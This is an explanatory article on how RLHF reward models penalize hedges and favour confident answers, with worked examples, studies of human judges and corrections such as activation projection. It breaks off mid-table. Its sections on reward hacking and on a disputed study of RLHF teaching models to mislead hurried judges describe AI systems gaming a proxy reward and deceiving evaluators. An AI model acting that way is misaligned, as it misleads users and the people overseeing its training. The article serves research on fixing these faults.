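# Training reward models to prefer cautious, supported answers over fluent, unsupported ones

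## How a reward model scores answers, and the comparison it gets wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that stage it continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions, so developers first teach it the question-and-answer format by having it imitate examples. They then use RLHF to improve its answers, because nobody can write down a formula for what makes one answer better than another. People compare answers, and developers fit a second model, called the reward model or preference model, to their choices. Developers then train the language model, which researchers call the policy during this training, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

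In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT and treats it today as one of several stages in training a model. A well-known weakness of the method is that the reward model often scores a confident, fluent answer above one with better support, or above one with a hedge (wording that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but"). The policy then learns to sound sure. The source of this weakness is easiest to see in the arithmetic of the score.

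### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for collecting comparisons with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives thirty-six, so their 33,000 prompts could yield many more comparisons than prompts. Each record holds a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Language models now supply many such judgements, although, according to Lambert, the leading labs still guard their human comparisons as a competitive asset.

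Labelers often grade how much better one answer is on a scale of several points, but training commonly keeps only which answer won. As Lambert points out, the winner is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both answers in a pair may be true or both false. When both are false, the reward model can learn only from whatever made one of them win, which may be its tone. The winner also depends on the instructions labelers follow. Where their criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first while collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

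To build the reward model, developers take a copy of the language model, remove the layer that outputs words and put in one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x and an answer y, that number is the score r(x, y). The comparisons come without scores attached, so the fit needs a bridge between the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It gives each contestant a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

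P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A difference in scores is therefore a forecast of what a judge will choose. Equal scores mean 50%. A lead of 0.4 means 60%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

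loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two tie, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and no point above which an answer counts as true. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero, but this is a convention. A figure of 73% is the predicted chance that judges will prefer answer A, not a direct measure of the chance that A is correct. If judges choose a certain false answer over a true one six times in ten, the best possible fit scores the false answer about 0.4 higher.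 That fit minimizes the loss, and more comparisons from the same judges would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened. The answer is 1869, but 1859 is an easy mistake because digging began that year. Here are four possible answers and the rank a sound reward model should give each.

| Answer | Wording | Desired place |
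|---|---|---|
| Correct and direct | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." | 1 |
| Correct and hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869." | 2 |
| Wrong and hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859." | 3 |
| Wrong and direct | "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." | 4 |

A reward model should score correct answers above wrong ones, whether or not they are hedged. If two answers are both correct, the direct one should score higher than the hedged one because the reader can act on it without looking anything up. If both are wrong, the hedged one should score higher because it warns the reader to check.

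Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, wrote this pair of requirements into a loss for reward models. They attach a high or a low confidence rating to the same answer and minimize

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The first term trains the model to score the better answer higher with high confidence than with low, and the second does the reverse for the worse answer. Neither term compares the two answers; that ranking comes from the ordinary reward model to which the loss is applied. The better and worse answers are the ones judges labeled "chosen" and "rejected", so the loss reproduces the ordering in the table only to the extent that the judges chose true answers.

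Over many questions the ordering can favour honesty, though it may seem unfair to an honest policy that a bluff that happens to be right scores higher than a sincere hedge on the same date. Suppose the policy's answers to questions of some type are right with probability p, and that hedging lowers the reward by a when the answer is right and raises it by b when the answer is wrong. Hedging then raises the average reward when (1 − p)b > pa, that is, when p < b / (a + b). If a and b are equal, this holds whenever the policy is right less than half the time. If b is three times a, the threshold rises to 75%. The sizes of the gaps therefore matter as well as their order, but a Bradley-Terry model sets the sizes by how lopsided the judges' votes were, which has no fixed relation to the harm a wrong date does.

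The trouble is that the value of a hedge has to change sign with the truth of the answer, and a reward model can manage that only where its score separates true from false. Often it separates them poorly. Its training data meanwhile contain pairs in which both answers were right and the judge sensibly took the plainer one, and pairs in which the judge did not know the date and went with the assured voice. Both sorts teach a general deduction for hedging. Call the deduction h, and call t the credit that the score gives to the true year over the false one. Putting the wrong and direct answer at zero, the scores are:

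- correct and direct: t
- correct and hedged: t − h
- wrong and hedged: −h
- wrong and direct: 0

For any positive h, the two wrong answers are ranked in the wrong order, and hedging now lowers the score at every level of p. Once h exceeds t, the flat "1859" also scores higher than the hedged "1869". For a famous date, t may be large enough to prevent this, but for an obscure one t is close to zero, so a small h is enough to cause it. With t = 0.5 and h = 0.9, the flat "1859" scores 0.4 higher than the hedged "1869", which gives the 60% preference from before. A real reward model does not simply add two terms like this, but Leng and colleagues measured this kind of bias toward stated confidence in working reward models.

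### Training the policy against the score

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward the answers that scored well. Left unrestrained, this can end in nonsense that happens to score highly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

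Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows large when the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely produce. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model and limits how far it can change to raise its score. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) notes that the penalty also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, used a coefficient of only 0.001 and acknowledged that the term "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

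No value of β puts a wrong ordering right. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Training thus multiplies the odds between any two answers by e^(score gap / β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce the hedged "1869" and the flat "1859", and the second leads by 0.4. With β = 1 the odds become 1.5 to 1 for the false answer, the same six in ten as among the judges. With β = 0.1 they become about 55 to 1. Actual training stops short of the exact solution, but it moves in that direction, and a mild lean among judges can end as a near-uniform habit in the policy.

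Developers can carry out this step in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each answer's reward with the prediction of a separate value model and clips the updates so that the policy changes only a little at a time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and instead samples several answers to a prompt, reinforcing those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because it applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, using β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the score. A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a check against a known correct answer, typically giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

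That last kind of check would rank both "1869" answers above both "1859" answers, which removes the worst error. But the two "1869" answers would tie, as would the two "1859" answers, so the policy would have no reason to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. The check also works only where someone already knows the correct answer.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a stricter definition. They write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy used in training, and call r* − r̃ the proxy gap. They count it as hacking only when training shifts probability toward answers that maximize r̃ while making r* worse. In the canal example, a policy that drops its hedges only from correct answers raises its score harmlessly, so it meets the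 first definition but not the second. A policy that drops them everywhere meets both, because it also removes the reader's only warning.

Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, so testing it on new questions with the same reward model will not expose the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to compressing many qualities into one number, which means that very different answers can receive the same score and an authoritative tone that reliably won approval can substitute for substance. In the conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they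 get. For the canal question, the chain runs from the true date to the judge's belief about it, then to the reward model's prediction of the judge's verdict, and finally to the policy's search for answers with a high predicted score.

Reward hacking can make answers too cautious as well as too confident. Lambert lists confident-sounding but unhelpful answers among the results of over-optimization, and needless hedging and self-doubt among its common signs in early chat models. Simply rewarding hedges would correct the first problem but encourage the second.

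### Two kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty-aware" can mean two unrelated things when applied to a reward model. One concerns doubt expressed in the answer. The reward model scores phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" as part of the answer, along with verbalized confidence, a confidence level that the answering model states as a number or in words. Methods that deal with this kind of doubt change what the score rewards. They include the loss of Leng and colleagues, as well as rewards for calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right) and for abstention (declining to answer because the answer is not known).

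The phrase can also refer to uncertainty in the reward model's own score. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for estimating this uncertainty, uses it this way. An ordinary reward model outputs one number, which doesn't show how well the limited comparisons it was trained on support that score. Methods such as ensembles and score bounds add a margin of error. Developers can then penalize or discard answers with uncertain scores, or decide which comparisons to collect next. Rewards that count supported claims or check citations test an answer against evidence, so they don't directly address either kind of uncertainty.

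An answer can express no doubt even when its score is uncertain, and vice versa. The score for the flat "1859" may rest on very few relevant comparisons. The hedged "1869" may have a low score that is quite secure, because the reward model has been fitted to thousands of pairs in which the hedged answer lost. If judges consistently mark hedges down, a margin of error doesn't help, because more comparisons shrink the margin without changing the deduction.

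## Preferred and helpful: what human judges reward

A judge's vote between two answers records which one looked better to the judge. Researchers can separately measure whether an answer leaves its reader better informed. They can ask readers how likely the answer is to be right, or have them use it to make a decision, and then compare the results with the truth. In the canal example, the flat "1859" may win the vote and still leave the judge worse informed than the hedged "1859" would have.

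RLHF works as intended only if preference and helpfulness mostly coincide. The case for expecting this has three premises:

1. Judges can tell which of two answers is better.
2. They choose that answer.
3. The reward model learns to predict their choices.

DeVilling (2025) argues in the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* that the method is fundamentally flawed because judges reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. The result, in DeVilling's view, is "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". Experiments on readers support a weaker claim, that truth is one of several influences on what people prefer and some of the others work against it.

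### Can judges tell which answer is better?

Readers without specialist knowledge often can't tell whether a model's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered exam and trivia questions and explained their answers. Across two experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that each answer was right. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that readers could not get from the explanations.

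The second experiment varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanation. Some readers saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some a short one, and some only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Readers trusted answers more when the wording was confident and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the sentence, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that length had no effect.

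This was a hard test because most participants knew little about the subject. On the multiple-choice questions they went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time. People do better on more familiar topics. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot exchanges about common health problems. Participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, and tentative wording made little difference. However, 36% accepted wrong advice about a headache with visual disturbance as accurate. The results are exploratory, because the researchers labeled the advice themselves, without a clinician, and did not vary accuracy and tone independently, but they are some evidence that accuracy affects people's judgments.

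Time pressure makes judging harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a model's choice and supporting argument in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than most people can read carefully in that time. Other judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues compared verdicts on the same models before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and judges accepted more of the wrong answers:

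| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model fitted to judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model fitted to general chat votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increase after RLHF is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They object to this particular demonstration but do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

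The figures from before RLHF are more reliable, because bugs in the RLHF stage can't have caused judges' mistakes about answers written before it. On the passage questions, judges were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

### Do they choose the answer they think is better?

Human judges may notice that an answer is false and still prefer it to a refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 599 people in the United States, who each rated 18 responses. These included verified answers, deliberately false ones and, in most groups, refusals. Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones for both accuracy and satisfaction, on five-point scales, but refusals satisfied them least. Unexplained refusals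 averaged just over 1.2 for satisfaction, where 1 meant "not at all satisfied". Giving a reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised this to 1.91 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent.

Participants marked answers down for being false, but they marked refusals down more. A reader who believes a false answer would usually have been better off with a refusal. Participants also did not rate a system's other answers as any more accurate when it refused some questions. The experiment is a limited guide to RLHF because participants rated responses one at a time instead of choosing between two, and because a flat refusal gives the reader less than a hedged answer does.

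Votes on real questions show a similar mixture of good and bad reasons. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a site where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better response. They collected 12,652 votes and fitted a Bradley-Terry model that included differences in features such as length and number of citations. Greater length and more citations were both associated with winning. One unit of length on their normalized scale corresponded to about 1.4 times the odds of winning (coefficient 0.334), and one unit of citation count to about 1.2 times the odds (0.209).

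For some 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. A voter who doesn't open the links can't tell whether a source is relevant, which would explain why the first two coefficients are so close. However, the data are correlational, and answers with more citations may also have come from more thorough searches. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarizes controlled experiments with similar findings, notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak.

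### What the reward model learns

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the best-known study of how judges treat doubt, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They compared how often chosen and rejected answers contained "weakeners", phrases that express doubt, and "strengtheners", phrases such as "I'm certain".

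| Type of phrase | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Expressions of doubt (weakeners) and of emphatic certainty (strengtheners) were both slightly but significantly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, annotators favored plain answers. They chose answers with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with strengtheners, and they chose plain answers 9% more often than strengthened ones. Readers take plain statements as confident anyway. In a separate test, 25 people were willing to rely on plain wording 86% of the time, strengthened wording 89% of the time, and weakened wording only about 10% of the time.

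These counts don't show whether judges disliked expressions of doubt or wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models exam questions, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with strengtheners. If the preference data had a similar pattern, judges who picked the correct answer would also have rejected more of the hedged ones. One of the four datasets also appears from its name to be synthetic, so the figures may not reflect human judgement alone.

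Zhou and colleagues then tested the reward model itself on questions about the capitals of various countries. They scored only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", without the capital that would follow. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those with strengtheners 0.82 and those with weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and weakened openings implies that judges would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Taken at face value, the reward model had greatly amplified the mild preference in the datasets.

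The size of that gap is unreliable, though, because the datasets contain full answers but the test used fragments. Audits that use controlled pairs of complete answers measure it better. The direction of the gap does match how policies behaved at the time. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models to express confidence, the versions without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF versions used more strengtheners. Since annotators hadn't favoured strengtheners, a penalty on weakeners alone could have produced that reversal. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't measure current reward models.

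### When a hedge deserves its low score

Judges may have good reason to mark some hedges down. A hedge is informative only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 80 are right. If it hedges 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, its hedged answers are right 80% of the time, the same as the rest, so the hedges add words but no information. If it instead hedges 8 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, its hedged answers are right 40% of the time and its unhedged answers 90%.

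Even then, a reader in a hurry may do well to ignore the hedge. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues gave one point for relying on a right answer, took one away for relying on a wrong one, and gave nothing for looking the answer up. Under that scoring, relying on all 100 answers earns 80 − 20 = 60 points, while looking up the 20 hedged answers and relying on the others earns 72 − 8 = 64. The extra four points may not be worth the trouble of reading the hedges. But if relying on a wrong answer loses five points, relying on everything loses 20 points overall, while looking up the hedged answers earns 32. Hedges are more useful when mistakes do more harm. A judge comparing answers on a screen usually loses little or nothing by believing a wrong one, so a vote that is sensible for the judge can be a poor guide to what someone choosing a medicine needs.

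People can learn to use informative hedges. In the trivia game, an imaginary assistant answered hard questions about capital cities, with strengtheners on its right answers and weakeners on its wrong ones. Players saw the result after every decision and made the right choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds, although Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless participants. When five of the early answers were confidently wrong, players' accuracy recovered only to 86% in the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable by then, compared with 98% when the five were right but needlessly hedged. Annotators making ordinary comparisons don't get this feedback, so they have less chance to learn which hedges to trust.

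Steyvers and colleagues also found that informative wording helped readers. To simulate a model that reports its uncertainty accurately, they kept only the ratings in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability. Readers' confidence then matched the accuracy of the answers more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them what the right one was.

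Other experiments give conflicting results on whether hedges help readers answer accurately. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate while lowering their confidence in the model and their willingness to act on its answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a comparison in which "I'm not sure" also reduced confidence and acceptance but did not improve accuracy. If the first finding is right, hedges can help people even while making them warier, and a reward model trained on how much people like an answer would miss that benefit.

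The way a warning is displayed also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at finding errors. A single signal for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking.

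A hedge can also explain the doubt, for example by pointing out that a finding rests on a small sample. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. When the lead scientist acknowledged limitations of this kind, students rated both the scientist and the journalists as more trustworthy, and their ratings of expertise did not change. The result may not carry over from human scientists to chatbots, but it suggests that people don't dislike every admission of doubt. A reward that penalizes a specific reason for doubt as much as a bare "I'm not sure" would discourage useful hedges as well as empty ones.

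### Judges with time and expertise

Most of this evidence comes from people who judged quickly, lacked expert knowledge or had no easy way to check answers, so it can't establish how specialists with time and sources would vote. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were no better at spotting wrong answers, but self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers but did not compare judges of differing ability. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts review 100 of the votes in their data. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The review tested whether users were voting at random, and many of the questions had no single correct answer.

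Careful judges would probably catch more errors. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the answer key for the passage questions, while hurried judges got the same kind of material wrong about four times in ten. In the canal example, more checking should raise t, the credit for the true year, but its effect on h, the deduction for hedging, is unknown. An expert who knows that the canal opened in 1869 could still choose an unhedged "1859" over a hedged one, and none of these studies asked experts to make that choice.

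## Hedging: correcting a reward model that penalizes doubt

Researchers have tested reward models many thousands of times on pairs that set a wrong answer stated without hedging against a hedged right one. The wrong answer scores higher more often than not. Nobody has yet given experts the same choice. A correction should remove the penalty only for hedges that are warranted.

### Which hedges are worth keeping

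A hedge signals doubt about a claim, as in "I think the canal opened in 1869." The "may" in "Ibuprofen may upset the stomach" usually isn't a hedge, because it describes what happens to some people, and the writer can be quite sure of that. Counts of hedges depend on what researchers classify as one. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements.

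Hedges are informative if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in full and again with a key detail removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Without prompting, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges were informative. But they were missing from three quarters of the wrong answers, where readers most needed them. The models also hedged wrong answers about as often when they had to guess the missing detail as when the question was complete (27.3% versus 22.3%, a difference that chance could explain).

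A policy can learn to hedge reflexively, whether or not its answer is right, when hedging is an easy way to raise its score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, penalizes excess hedging. Each caption is allowed a number of hedges that grows with its length, and each hedge beyond that number multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Five extra hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its value. The penalty counts hedges without checking whether they apply to the doubtful claims, so it limits reflexive hedging but can't make the remaining hedges informative.

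A model may also hedge on a fact it always gets right, as in "I'm not sure, but I think Paris is the capital of France." Even a model whose hedges are informative overall may do this. Each of these hedges prompts the reader to check an answer that didn't need checking.

A reward model sees one answer at a time, so it has no way to tell whether a policy hedges everything. What it can do is score a hedge up on a wrong answer and down on a right one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, take this as their standard. Writing C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for an added expression of uncertainty, they require

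r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

This is the order of the four canal answers. The researchers require it only of a reward model with some ability on the task, since one that can't distinguish 1869 from 1859 has no basis for the ordering.

### An audit of five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the DeBERTa language model. One of the Skywork models led the public ranking of reward models at the time. The roughly 27,000 test questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, exam subjects, general reasoning, and factual questions with plausible wrong answers. They gave each answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." The content was identical, so any difference in score came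 from the wording. Counts of phrases in chosen and rejected answers had shown that annotators mildly disliked doubt, but those counts could not separate the effect of wording from the effect of content.

All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, they picked it over a wrong answer an average of 22.6 percentage points less often. The table shows each model's results before and after the correction described below, with the four collections weighted equally.

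| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged right beats direct wrong | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

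The deduction for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On the exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it ranked them wrongly. In terms of the canal example, h was large and nearly constant, while t varied with the question.

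One of the twenty combinations of model and question set was an exception. On the factual questions with plausible wrong answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct one 62.6% of the time. It also favoured the direct version of a correct answer in 84.6% of the cases it ranked correctly but only 23.5% of those it ranked wrongly. So a reward model can treat hedges sensibly without correction, although this one did not do so on school mathematics.

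The audit tested a single hedging phrase on short answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show how these models score a hedge that gives its reasons or one in the middle of a long reply.

### Removing the direction that encodes hedging

The correction changes the reward model's internal numbers and leaves its training alone. As a reward model reads an answer, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and its last layer converts that list into the score. Fein and colleagues work on the activation just before that last step:

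1. They run many pairs of hedged and direct answers through the reward model and record the activation v at the end of each.
2. They average the activations of the hedged answers, average those of the direct answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Everything the two groups share, such as the questions and the content of the answers, cancels out.
3. They scale the difference to length 1. The result, d, is the direction in which activations move when someone adds a hedge.
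4. For any new answer, they measure how far its activation extends along d and subtract that part before the last layer computes the score:

v_new = v − α (d · v) d.

Here d · v is the component of v along d, and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 1 removes this component entirely, which is called null-space projection.

Suppose, as a simple example, that an activation has two numbers. The first is the credit for the true year and the second is the amount of hedging. The last layer computes the score as the first minus 0.9 times the second. The hedged "1869" has activation (0.5, 1) and scores −0.4, while the unhedged "1859" has activation (0, 0) and scores 0. Projecting out the hedging direction, (0, 1), changes (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), so the hedged "1869" now scores 0.5 and beats the unhedged "1859", which still scores 0.

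In this small example, the hedged and direct "1869" would then tie, which falls short of the full ordering. Real reward models came closer because the projection preserved some information about the fit between hedges and doubtful answers. When a corrected model ranked the answers correctly, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one about 65% of the time, averaged over models and question sets. When it ranked them wrongly, it usually scored the hedged version higher, though school mathematics was the main exception.

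The correction behind that 65% also led the reward models to favor some unnecessary hedges. Before the correction, most of the models scored a direct right answer above a hedged version of it almost every time. Afterwards, the hedged version scored higher about a third of the time, even on questions the reward model could answer. A policy trained against these scores would sometimes earn more reward by hedging an answer it could reliably get right. Fein and colleagues tested the hedging correction on fixed answers and did not train a policy with it, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to do this.

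Removing one direction is enough only if the model stores hedging mainly along that direction. To test this, a simple classifier was trained to tell hedged from direct answers by their activations. Before the removal, it scored 0.81 to 1.00 across the five models, where 0.5 is chance. After the one direction it used was removed, a new classifier scored only 0.52 to 0.56, so a single direction carried nearly all of the signal, at least for this phrase.

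The correction did little harm elsewhere. RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models pick the best of several answers to chat, reasoning and safety prompts, and average accuracy on it was 70.1% before and after the correction. The four newer models changed by less than a point, and DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate, from 1 to 10, how much uncertainty each answer expressed in the 257 cases where the correction changed the winner. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. The direction therefore captures some doubt expressed in ordinary prose as well as in the phrase that defined it.

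Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, but training also depends on the margin. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 10.7 to 7.6 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 20.2 to 5.2 for another Skywork model. With the same β, a smaller gap makes training favour the better answer less strongly, so a developer who switched to the corrected model would probably have to lower β to compensate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can also lead training toward a related one.

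### The same operation on stated confidence

Fein and colleagues also tried the method on answers that end in "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". For each correct answer, they recorded which ending the reward model scored highest. They computed the Spearman correlation between that confidence rating and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A correlation of 1 means that higher ratings always went with questions the model got right, and 0 means no relation. This is a looser test than calibration because it measures only whether confidence and correctness rise together.

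Removing the directions for the three levels raised the correlation for some models and lowered it for others. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, it rose from 0.182 to 0.386, the best result of any model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.350 to 0.129, probably because this model's confidence directions also held information about which answers were right, and the projection deleted that information along with the bias.

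At half strength (α = 0.5), the correlation stayed at 0.353 for Skywork-Llama-8B and rose from 0.271 to 0.332 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but full strength cut it to 0.102 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. At α = 1.5 it nearly vanished in all the models. The right strength can't be picked in advance, so a developer needs questions with known answers to tune it for each reward model. Even with the best tuning, the correlation is modest.

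### Training confidence into the reward

Leng and colleagues started from the same fault. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers and added a stated confidence to each answer, using a random whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They found that one widely used reward model scored the high-confidence version of the same answer above the low-confidence version 2,908 times to 76 for chosen answers, and 2,785 times to 177 for rejected answers. When the chosen answer had low confidence and the rejected one had high confidence, the model scored the rejected answer higher slightly more than half the time, compared with about one time in six when neither had a stated confidence.

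The first remedy, PPO-M, adjusts a reward model that can already rank answers, using the two-part confidence loss given earlier. Each pair of answers becomes four training examples: chosen with high confidence, chosen with low, rejected with high, and rejected with low. After this adjustment, rejected answers scored higher with low confidence in 1,855 cases and with high confidence in 1,127, reversing the earlier pattern. Chosen answers still scored higher with high confidence, by 1,915 cases to 1,069, and the model's ability to rank plain answers barely changed.

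PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and alters the reward during training. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts ask the policy to state its confidence from 0 to 10. For those answers, the method strips out the stated confidence, scores what remains, and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + w (r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is 2. The term r̄ is a running average of recent scores; at each step it keeps nine tenths of its old value and takes one tenth from the newest batch. Suppose r̄ is 1:

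| Answer | Score r | Stated confidence s | Adjustment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
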